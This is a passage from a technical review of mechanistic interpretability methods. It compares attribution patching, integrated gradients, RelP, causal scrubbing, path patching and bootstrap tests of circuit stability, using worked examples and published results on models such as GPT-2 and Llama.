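
Attribution patching needed far fewer passes than any of these methods, and AtP\* improved on it further when the goal was to find every important component. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated texts, so its success does not seem to depend on closely matched prompts. GradDrop helped less over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to be specific to a pair. For sets of many pairs, Kramár and colleagues recommend using the softmax repair alone for attention components and ordinary attribution patching for neurons.

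These tests measure only the order of the scores. A method that made every effect ten times too small would still pass if it kept the right order.

### Errors from later layers

The softmax repair corrects the first step after a query or key. Zhang and Wang studied head outputs and MLP neurons, and found that most of the error came from the network's later response. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network's response to a neuron was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

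They therefore computed the curvature term for the whole network. This does not require the full Hessian, because differentiating the gradient once more in the direction of the patch gives $H\delta$. It does require separate backward passes for each component, so it loses much of the speed of attribution patching. To decide which components need it, they divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate:

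$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\,\delta|}{2\,|\nabla m(a)\cdot\delta|}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the omitted curvature is as large as the score. In the sigmoid example the ratio is 3.5, a clear sign that the score is unreliable. Adding the correction of −0.060 to the estimate of −0.017 helps little, because the total of −0.077 is still only about a tenth of the true change.

In GPT-2 small, such an error lowered the rank of L4H11, a head that helps to detect the repeated name in IOI. The head ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. The error had little effect on the overall selection, since attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest.

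The warning ratio gives many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flags were correct.

Averaging over more prompts does not necessarily remove this kind of error. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the total error. They also found that a component's error tends to recur across prompts for the same task, so an average over a thousand prompts can be very stable and still wrong.

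Because the errors are this regular, they can be corrected. In two Qwen models, Zhang and colleagues patched heads exactly on a small set of prompts, recorded each head's average error, and added it to the head's estimate on new prompts. On a fact-completion task, this cut the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79%. Estimating the average effects from the small set's exact measurements alone was 6 to 15 times worse, apparently because the errors vary less between prompts than the effects do.

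### Integrated gradients along one component's path

Integrated gradients gives the exact effect of a patch if the path changes only that component's output. To see why, let the output move in a straight line from $a$ to $a+\delta$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. By the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$\int_0^1 \nabla m(a+t\delta)\cdot\delta\; dt = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt}\,m(a+t\delta)\,dt = m(a+\delta)-m(a)$$

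In practice, researchers approximate integrated gradients by adding up a finite number of steps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that with a single step, the method is as vulnerable to saturation as an ordinary gradient. In the sigmoid example, which starts at 6, taking the gradient at the middle of each of five steps gives −0.74, close to the true −0.73. Taking it at the start of each step gives only −0.58.

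Zhang and Wang tested this version one head at a time, using the log probability of the correct token as the metric. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the "greater-than" task, the model completes a range of years with a later year.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With curvature term | Curvature term, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
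|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |

In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error, because the patches were too large for a second-order approximation. The remaining errors of integrated gradients are harder to explain. The exact integral along a patch has no error, yet 40.6% remained on facts in Gemma, and raising the number of steps from 10 to 35 did not reduce the error on IOI in Pythia-410M. Step size is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause. The integrated path may have differed from the measured patch.

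The exact version also takes more compute than patching when applied to a single component. Integrating with ten steps takes ten forward and ten backward passes, while patching gives the same quantity in one forward pass. Integration saves compute only when one path serves many components, for example when a researcher interpolates a whole layer and reads off a score for each neuron. But the neurons' activations then change together, so each score includes a share of their interactions.

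### Interpolating the whole input: EAP-IG

EAP-IG scores the connections between components using the version of integrated gradients that blends the two prompts' token vectors. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, it multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the average gradient with respect to $v$'s input. One set of passes is enough to score every connection, but the scores are not exact.

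First, the other components change along the path, so the gradient reflects many mixtures of clean and corrupted context. This is why a redundant component in the earlier OR-gate example scored halfway between its noising and denoising effects.

The second reason applies even when there is only one component. Suppose its output is $a = t^2$ when the input is a fraction $t$ of the way from corrupted to clean, and the metric is $a^2$. Patching the component changes the metric from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. The gradient is $2a = 2t^2$, which averages 2/3 over $t$, so EAP-IG with many steps gives a score of about 2/3. The score is too low because EAP-IG spaces its steps evenly in the input, while the component's output changes slowly at first and quickly later. Interpolating the output itself spaces the steps evenly in $a$ and gives exactly 1.

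EAP-IG can still find the important components because it averages gradients over the steep part of a curve, which a single gradient might miss. But its score can differ from the result of an exact patch for reasons other than numerical error, and using more steps will not remove that difference.

### RelP and the backward pass

RelP costs the same as attribution patching but takes its rules for the backward pass from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs so that the shares add up to the total. *RelP* uses these rules for transformers:

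| Part of the model | What RelP does in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Treats the divisor as a constant |
| Activation function, such as GELU | Writes it as $z\cdot\Phi(z)$ and treats $\Phi(z)$ as a constant |
| Attention | Treats the attention weights as constants |
| Product of two signals | Gives each signal half of the usual gradient |

The normalisation rule, which holds the divisor constant, fixes a failure that occurs when a patch turns the residual stream by a large angle. Suppose a patch replaces a residual stream vector $u$ with a perpendicular vector $v$ of the same length, and the metric is the normalised vector's component in the direction of $u$. The patch lowers the metric from 1 to 0. But the gradient at $u$ is zero, because moving along $u$ changes only the vector's length, which normalisation removes, and moving along $v$ has no first-order effect on the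 metric. The attribution patching estimate is therefore also zero. Holding the divisor constant gives the correct estimate, −1. A single head usually turns the stream much less, so the failure should mainly affect large components.

RelP's rule for activation functions replaces the tangent with a straight line from the origin through the current point. This line gives the exact change when a patch moves $z$ to zero and an approximation for other patches. RelP is therefore a different linear model of the network rather than a more precise Taylor estimate.

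*RelP* compares both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. It reports the largest gain for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the Pearson correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. A few extreme values may account for much of that difference. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching does badly on the first MLP, which acts as an extension of the token embedding, and misjudging a single block with a very large effect can greatly lower a Pearson correlation.

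Gains were smaller for attention outputs. The attention rule may partly explain this, because some heads in the IOI circuit work by changing where later heads attend. The rule would also give every query and key a score of zero, while AtP\* recomputes their effect on attention exactly.

*RelP* also reports that circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M were about as faithful when selected with RelP as with ten-step integrated gradients. The scores may still have differed, since EAP-IG and RelP often select different components.

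### A correlation of 0.05 on Pythia-70m

Attribution patching succeeded in Kramár and colleagues' tests but did much worse in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), which used it to predict the effect of mean-ablating each of the six blocks of Pythia-70m. The Pearson correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.05, and the predictions were 10 to 100 times too small. Integrated gradients with 32 steps reached a correlation of 0.98.

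The second figure is weak evidence about integrated gradients as a method. McCann interpolated one block at a time between its mean and its actual output, so the exact integral equals the mean-ablation effect by construction. McCann acknowledges this and treats the match as a check on the calculation.

The first figure is a real failure, but the two studies measured different things:

| | Kramár and colleagues | McCann |
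|---|---|---|
| Model size | 410 million to 12 billion parameters | 70 million parameters |
| Components | Neurons and parts of heads, at one token position | Whole blocks |
| Replacement | Output on another prompt | Mean output |
| Metric | Log probability of one token | Average loss on ordinary text |
| Measure of success | Passes needed to find the top components | Pearson correlation of effect sizes |

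McCann's test replaces whole blocks, and changes that large make attribution patching less accurate. The choice of metric probably matters even more. McCann's explanation is that gradients near the end of training are small and mostly noise. A more specific reason applies when the metric is the average training loss.

Multiplying a component's output by a factor $s$ has the same effect as multiplying its output weights and bias by $s$. Training adjusts these until small changes no longer lower the average loss, so when $m$ is the training loss and $x$ is text like the training data,

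$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[m(x;\, c\leftarrow s\,a_c(x))\big]\Big|_{s=1}\approx 0$$

Zero ablation moves $s$ from 1 to 0, and its first-order estimate is minus this derivative. The estimate is therefore about zero for every component, however important the component is. Mean ablation also adds a constant to the output, which is the same as changing the bias, and training has flattened the loss in that direction too. Both estimates differ from zero only because of sampling noise and incomplete training.

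This argument doesn't apply to the logit difference on IOI prompts, because training did not minimise that quantity. It also doesn't imply that the estimate is zero on a single prompt, where there are no slopes from other text to cancel it out. Both results can therefore be right. Attribution patching is useful for shortlisting small components that may matter for a specific behaviour, but it predicts poorly how much a model's average loss will rise when a block is removed.

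McCann also used a very small sample, eight sequences of 128 tokens, and a correlation over six blocks is imprecise. Treating the blocks as a random sample gives a 95% interval of about −0.79 to 0.83. Better evidence comes from five small transformers, each with ten components, that McCann trained to match brackets. The correlations were −0.63, −0.22, −0.19, 0.11 and 0.59, so the failure recurs, but the sign of the correlation varies between models.

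### Weight gradients in four-layer transformers

Gradient size is a different score from attribution patching, so evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the other. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested gradient size in small transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each model had 16 heads and 4 MLP blocks. Ye trained the models on lists of 3 to 7 numbers and tested them on lists of 8 to 11.

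Ye scored each component by the size of the loss gradient with respect to its weights, adjusted for the number of weights, and compared this score with the fall in accuracy after mean ablation. The average rank correlation was 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting, where correlations for individual models ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Zero ablation gave similar averages of 0.73 and 0.34.

A weight gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in the component's parameters, not in its output. Unlike an attribution patching score, it isn't calculated from a difference between two prompts, and taking its absolute value discards the sign. Ye's results are therefore evidence against using weight gradients to decide which parts of a model to prune, and only indirect evidence about attribution patching.

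In sorting, the errors depended on the layer. Across ten models, weight gradients strongly overrated 21 of the 40 heads in the second layer and strongly underrated one. In the last layer, they strongly overrated none and strongly underrated 17. Average gradient size fell from 0.172 in the second layer to 0.052 in the last, so a head's layer affected its score regardless of what the head did.

Ye attributes the overrating to redundancy. Ablating an overrated component alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating several together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this ratio divides the joint effect by the average effect of one component, when it should divide by the sum of the separate effects.

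Ye's method section describes removing the top two components of each class. If the joint test removed two, their separate effects add up to 6.2 points and the ratio is about 7. If it removed every overrated head, an average of 3.5 per model, the ratio is about 4. Ye also gives a second figure for ablating overrated components in the sorting task, a 25.4-point fall, but doesn't reconcile it with the 43.8.

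Even a ratio of 4 shows that the components back each other up, though not in every model. In one, the joint loss from two components was 14 points, less than the sum of their separate losses, which averaged 9. Redundancy also explains why removing one component has a small effect, but not why its gradient is large. In the OR-gate example, the redundant components had a gradient of zero on the clean prompt. The larger gradients of early layers explain more directly why these heads ranked so high.

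## How can causal scrubbing contradict a ranking?

The methods described so far give each component its own score. Causal scrubbing scores a whole hypothesis about a model, so it can test whether the top-ranked components together account for a behaviour. Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced it in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a series of posts from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. If a hypothesis implies that two activations are interchangeable, swapping them should not affect the model's performance.

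### From hypothesis to score

Suppose a network receives three numbers. A researcher thinks that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D combines the two checks with an OR. The third number and component C have no role in this hypothesis. The test has four steps:

1. **State the hypothesis as a graph.** The researcher draws the model as a graph of computations, draws a simpler graph that contains only the hypothesised features, and matches each node of the simpler graph to a node of the model.
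2. **Unfold the network.** A component can affect the output by several routes. The researcher gives every path from input to output its own copy of the input, so that different paths can receive different inputs.
3. **Resample.** Working backwards from the output, the researcher replaces each activation with its value on a random input that is equivalent under the hypothesis. If the original input is (5, 6, 7), A's activation may come from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. C's activation may come from any input.
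4. **Measure what survives.** The researcher repeats this many times and compares the average loss with that of the intact model.

The usual score is the share of performance recovered:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. A perfect hypothesis scores 100%, and a very bad one can score below zero.

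The usual test of a circuit leaves it intact and ablates everything else. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that causal scrubbing also replaces the values inside the circuit with values from inputs that share the relevant feature, so it can test what components compute as well as which ones matter.

### A cut-off as a hypothesis

A ranking doesn't specify what any component computes, so it leads to a simple hypothesis: everything below rank $k$ may be resampled. If $L$ is the set of components below the cut-off, single-component noising and the joint test check different conditions:

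$$\text{single: } m(x;\, j \leftarrow a_j(x')) \approx m(x) \text{ for each } j \in L \qquad \text{joint: } m(x;\, L \leftarrow a_L(x')) \approx m(x)$$

The first condition does not imply the second, because small effects add up. If 124 low-ranked heads each contribute 0.01 to a logit difference of 3.5, resampling them all removes 1.24, more than a third of the difference. Components can also be redundant, as in the earlier model $y = (a + b - ab) + 0.4c$, where noising gave $a$ and $b$ scores of 0 and ranked $c$ first.

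The table shows results for four sets of components in that model. In each row, one set keeps its original values and every other component takes its value from the other prompt. The share explained is $1 - d/1.4$, where $d$ is the average size of the change in $y$ and 1.4 is the change from replacing every component.

| Components kept | Change on the clean prompt | Change on the corrupted prompt | Average size | Share explained |
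|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | −1 | +1 | 1 | 29% |
| $a$ | −0.4 | +1.4 | 0.9 | 36% |
| $a$ and $c$ | 0 | +1 | 0.5 | 64% |
| $a$ and $b$ | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 71% |

Keeping only $c$, the top component by noising, explains 29% of the behaviour, although $a$ and $b$ each passed when tested alone. This result contradicts the cut-off after $c$ but not the order of the ranking, because $c$ still has the largest effect of any component removed alone.

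The joint test also doesn't settle which ranking is better. Denoising ranks $a$ and $b$ above $c$, while the top two components by noising are $c$ and either $a$ or $b$. The denoising pair explains slightly more, but on the clean prompt alone, only the noising pair preserves the output perfectly.

Causal scrubbing draws replacements at random, so its result also depends on how they are drawn. Suppose half of the prompts in the dataset are clean. If $a$ and $b$ take their values from the same random prompt, both are 0 half of the time, and $y$ on the clean prompt falls by 0.5 on average. If they take their values from separate prompts, both are 0 only a quarter of the time, and the average fall is 0.25. With five redundant components and separate draws, the average fall would be about 0.03. By default, Redwood Research takes all the unimportant inputs to a given component from one random prompt,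 which makes this kind of redundancy easier to detect.

### The parenthesis classifier

Redwood Research tested causal scrubbing on a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and every closing one matches an earlier opening one. The model has three layers with two heads each and classifies 99.99% of random strings correctly.

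In the first hypothesis, two heads check for equal numbers, a third checks the nesting, and nothing else contributes directly to the answer. This hypothesis recovered 88% of performance. The first two heads also seemed to check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis, and adding that check to the hypothesis raised the figure to 93%.

The researchers then added claims about where these heads get their information. The hypothesis recovered 88% of performance with the claims about the first two heads, 84% with the claims about the third, and 72% with both sets. Performance was likely to fall because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. The final hypothesis combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

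A score of 72% is lower than a model could get by ignoring its input. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a model that always gave that probability would have a loss of 0.57, which is a score of 87% on the same scale. The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22.

The researchers acknowledged they should have reported this comparison. They argued the hypothesis was still meaningful, because the scrubbed model makes very confident predictions and would probably beat the constant guess if its outputs were rescaled. The scrubbed model's accuracy gives this argument some support, because it classified 82% of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. But a few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote that they no longer knew how to interpret intermediate scores.

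### Induction heads

The second test concerned induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is "A", an induction head raises the probability of "B". In the standard account, a head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it. The induction head then attends to the token marked "A", which is "B", and copies it.

*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The researchers chose text where induction was likely to help. Resampling the two induction heads raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The table gives the share of this gap that each hypothesis recovered. The first three columns are for scrubbing the inputs to the induction heads' queries, keys and values separately, and the last is for scrubbing all three together.

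| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average attention of first-layer heads to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats three of those heads as attending only to the current token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

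The standard account involves only three heads in this model, the two induction heads and one previous-token head. Its 35% score shows that it leaves out a lot. The refined hypotheses recovered most of the loss by restoring information from other first-layer heads. The last one scores slightly lower than the one before it, but the researchers preferred it because it is more specific about what those heads do.

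Scrubbing the queries, keys and values separately lost 49%, 21% and 10% of the gap, a total of 80%, while scrubbing them together lost 65%. A joint test can therefore show less damage than the sum of the single tests. The parts depend on one another here, so scrubbing a head's values can do less additional harm if the head already attends to the wrong token.

### False hypotheses that pass

A wrong hypothesis can score 100% if its errors cancel. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) gives the example of a program that should add up a list of numbers but always gives a total 2 too high. The last number is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the false hypothesis is that this number is irrelevant. Resampling it leaves the error at 2 half the time, lowers it to 0 a quarter of the time and raises it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis scores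 100%.

Averaging can also hide the failure of the hypothesis that only $c$ matters in the OR example. Scrubbing under this hypothesis changes $y$ by −1 on the clean prompt and +1 on the corrupted one, so the average of $y$ over both prompts stays the same. A researcher can see the failure only by measuring the change on each prompt before averaging.

Redwood Research compared averages so that a hypothesis would not have to explain random noise in the model. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends examining the loss on each prompt instead, which Redwood's researchers had also begun to do. In a comment on that post, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, suggested searching for the set of permitted swaps that makes a hypothesis look worst. One of the post's authors replied that this would avoid the post's main examples of failure, although the worst case might reveal less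 about how wrong a hypothesis is.

Resampling can also raise the score by breaking up harmful correlations. In one parenthesis experiment, performance recovered rose from 77% to 84% when the researchers drew parts of a head's input from separate strings. Together, these parts had carried a signal that wrongly pushed the scrubbed model towards "unbalanced", and sampling them separately diluted it. The researchers did not take the higher score as evidence for the more specific hypothesis.

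A hypothesis may also pass because it is too coarse. For positive numbers, $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ and $x_0 > x_1$ always give the same answer, so a test that treats the whole calculation as one node can't show which one the model computes. Similarly, a ranking can score well because its cut-off keeps many components. Keeping every component always scores 100%, so comparing two rankings is informative only if both keep the same number of components.

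The dataset also limits the test. If no other prompt has the required feature, the researcher has nothing to swap in. If two features always occur together, scrubbing cannot show which one a component detects.

Others objected that the method sets too high a standard for a circuit. Shlegeris replied that scrubbing computes a strong prediction of the hypothesis, and that he did not see how the hypothesis could be true if the prediction failed. This is a good reply when a researcher claims that the low-ranked components do not matter. It is less convincing against the weaker claim that the top components produce most of the behavior. Spoofing may also explain part of a low score.

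### Path patching

Causal scrubbing can also be very slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that the number of paths through a branching network grows exponentially and that each path needs part of a forward pass. In GPT-2 small, a path can skip a layer's attention or go through any of 12 heads, and can then skip the MLP or go through it. That gives 26 options per layer, so the model's 12 layers have $26^{12}$ (about $10^{17}$) paths, even without counting token positions separately. A simple hypothesis can group most of these paths together, but a detailed one may not.

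Path patching is a restricted form of causal scrubbing that needs less computation because it uses only two inputs. Paths hypothesized to matter receive the original prompt, and all others receive one alternative prompt. Unlike in causal scrubbing, the hypothesis specifies only whether each path matters, not what each component computes. Wang and colleagues used an early version to measure how one head affects another, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended it to any set of paths in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes path patching as equivalent to resample ablation of the connections between components.

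For a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, whose outputs add to a residual stream, the unfolded calculation is

$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

All four inputs are normally the same. Suppose $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ triples its input, the original input is 1 and the alternative is 0. The final output is normally 12. Replacing $f_0$'s output everywhere lowers the final output by 8, to 4. Replacing only $x_3$ lowers it by 6, and replacing only $x_1$ lowers it by 2. Path patching separates the part of $f_0$'s effect that passes through $f_1$ from the part that reaches the output directly.

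Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also used it to retest the standard account of induction in a two-layer model. They averaged the absolute change in loss on each token, so gains and losses could not cancel. The first hypothesis explained 28.2% of the behaviour and the final one 73.5%. Both figures are lower than the 35% and 86% from causal scrubbing, but the text and the hypotheses differed too, so the stricter measure may not be the only reason. They found that one induction head also raises the probability of tokens that have already appeared, whatever came before them.

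The same paper comes closest to testing a ranking in the way described above. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", with different numbers for N. They ranked its 144 heads by the effect of patching each one alone, then kept the top heads and patched all the others together. Keeping two heads recovered 72.8% of the loss and keeping eight recovered 98.0%, so in this case a short list from single-component tests passed the joint test. But the MLPs could use the original number throughout, so the result applies only to the choice of heads.

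A high score also doesn't show that the list is complete. If a model's answer is the majority vote of five identical components, any three of them are enough to reproduce it, even though the other two do the same job.

On these prompts, path patching singled out fewer heads than zero ablation or adding noise to the input. This may be partly because the alternative prompt always contained another number. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspected that two heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Adding noise to those heads' inputs lowered the probability of a numerical continuation from 88.1% to 82.5% for one head and 83.9% for the other, while patching in a different number left it at about 88%. They caution that it is impossible to be sure which method is more accurate without a known correct answer.

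No published study appears to have ranked the same components by ablation, patching and gradients and then tested each ranking with causal scrubbing at the same cut-off. In a later review of the original causal scrubbing post, Shlegeris writes that the method has had little follow-up, partly because it is tedious to implement and makes researchers' explanations look bad. He describes his team's scrubbing results on IOI as mediocre.

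## How stable is a ranking when the method stays the same?

A ranking can change even when the model, task and method stay the same, because each score is an average over a sample of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) found that one method, run on different samples of the same data, can select quite different parts of a model. When two methods disagree, some of the difference may therefore be instability that each would show on its own.

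### Variation from prompt to prompt

Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of noising each connection between components in GPT-2 small, on each prompt, for IOI and the greater-than task. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect. When they estimated the effects with attribution patching instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

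The exact effects vary because a connection matters more on some prompts than on others. The gradient estimates vary more because they also contain approximation error, which a better estimator could reduce.

Suppose two components have mean effects of 0.30 and 0.28, each with a standard deviation of 0.15, and a researcher scores them on 100 prompts. The standard error of each mean is 0.15/√100 = 0.015. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.015 = 0.0212, and the chance that a new sample reverses the order is

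$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.30 - 0.28}{0.0212}\right) = \Phi(-0.94) \approx 0.17$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The order flips in about one resample in six. Reducing this to one in twenty would take about 300 prompts. If the standard deviation were 0.30, as it might be for a gradient estimate, the order would flip in nearly one resample in three.

The errors in the two scores are often correlated because both scores come from the same prompts. If the correlation between the two components' effects is $r$, the standard error of the difference is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$ relative to the independent case. The order flips in fewer than one resample in fifty when $r = 0.8$, but in more than one in five when $r = -0.5$, which could arise if the components matter on different prompts. Resampling the difference between the two scores on each prompt is therefore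 better than comparing two separate error bars.

### Circuits from resampled data

Méloux and colleagues tested how this variation affects circuits by sampling the original prompts with replacement to make 100 datasets (bootstrapping). They ran EAP-IG on each dataset and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They also tried new datasets from the same task and paraphrased prompts. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the tasks included subject–verb agreement.

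The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 for bootstrapped data, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. These averages cover different cases because there were no paraphrases for subject–verb agreement. For the five cases with results from all three tests, the bootstrap average was only 0.43.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
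| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable under a change of prompts than the individual connections are under sampling noise. This is hard to reconcile with how a bootstrap works. It imitates drawing a fresh sample of the same size, so it should produce about as much variation as a new dataset, not more. The circuits for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B also disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test, but only 15% with new datasets. The tests therefore probably differed in some other way, perhaps in the number of prompts.

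Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small passes. It scores a perfect 1.00, but the circuit appears to consist of a single connection.

A fixed threshold is also harder for small circuits to meet. If two circuits each have $k$ connections and share all but one, their Jaccard index is $(k-1)/(k+1)$. That is 0.98 for 100 connections but 0.71 for six, so swapping a single borderline connection can put a small circuit below the threshold.

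Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they computed exact effects only in GPT-2 small, and that they tested the stability of circuits only for EAP-IG and related methods, on three simple tasks. They argue that other methods face the same problem, since any method has to average over a finite sample and then apply a cut-off. They also note that high instability doesn't prove that the evidence can't single out one circuit.

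The Jaccard index treats all connections as equally important, so it can miss a stable core. Méloux and colleagues found 330 greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small by varying several choices at once, and these circuits give some evidence of such a core. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of the circuits, and a handful appeared in more than 80% of them.

### Changing the settings

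Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed how they computed the scores. The table shows each circuit's Jaccard index with the median circuit, which is roughly the most typical of the set. The first four rows are for EAP-IG with different settings, and the last three are for related methods.

| Version | GPT-2 small, IOI | Llama-Instruct, IOI | Llama-Instruct, greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
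| Sum over prompts, corrupted values | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Median over prompts, corrupted values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Sum over prompts, mean values | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Sum over prompts, mean values by position | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Attribution patching | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Average of clean and corrupted gradients | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.42 |

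In GPT-2 small, changing EAP-IG's settings had little effect on the circuit, but switching to another method often had a large effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, either change could produce an almost completely different circuit.

The lowest figure for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 0.07, comes from two circuits, with nine and six connections, that share only one. It is weak evidence about whether good circuits would differ, because these two are so small and because all seven IOI circuits for this model disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The 0.09 on the greater-than task is stronger evidence, because both circuits disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts. But one has 10 connections and the other 28, so their index could not have been higher than 0.36.

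### Reducing the estimator's noise

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced some of this instability by changing how EAP-IG weights its gradients. Let $g_k$ be the gradient at step $k$ of $K$ along the path from the corrupted to the clean prompt, and $a_k$ the component's output at that step. For a single output number, the two scores are

$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad \text{conductance: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

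EAP-IG gives every step equal weight, while conductance weights each gradient by how much the output changed during that step. In the earlier example, where the output was $t^2$ and EAP-IG gave 2/3, conductance gives the true effect of 1 if the steps are small enough.

The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second component's output rises evenly along the path and adds 0.8 to the metric. EAP-IG scores it at 0.8, above the first component's 0.67, although patching ranks the first component higher. Wu and colleagues prove that when patching effects add up, conductance always preserves their order, while integrated gradients does not always do so.

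They then drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and compared the circuits. In four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, conductance circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG circuits and were about as faithful.

### How the metric changes the order

Changing the metric changes the quantity being estimated, so adding prompts will not make rankings from two metrics converge. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that most patching effects add up when measured in logits, and that measuring in probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and shrinks them elsewhere.

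For example, suppose the probability of the right answer is $\sigma(z)$, and $z$ is −5 on one corrupted prompt and −0.5 on another. Restoring component X adds 2 to $z$ on the first prompt only, and restoring Y adds 1 on the second only.

| Component | Mean effect on $z$ | Mean effect on probability |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.12 |

X ranks first by logit and Y ranks first by probability. On a single prompt, both metrics would give the same ranking, because $\sigma$ always rises with $z$. The rankings differ here because averaging probabilities gives little weight to prompts where the answer remains unlikely.

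Zhang and Nanda found a reversal of this kind when they studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They added noise to the subject's name, restored MLP outputs at different tokens and summed the effects over layers. The last token of the name had 1.74 times the effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference.

Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. On IOI, Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. After they swapped the repeated name, the right answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The cut-off was −0.027, and one of the two heads known to oppose the right answer scored −0.022, so it went undetected. When they used three unrelated names, the probability fell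 to 0.0005 and neither head was detectable. The logit difference has no such limit, and both heads were still detectable with it.

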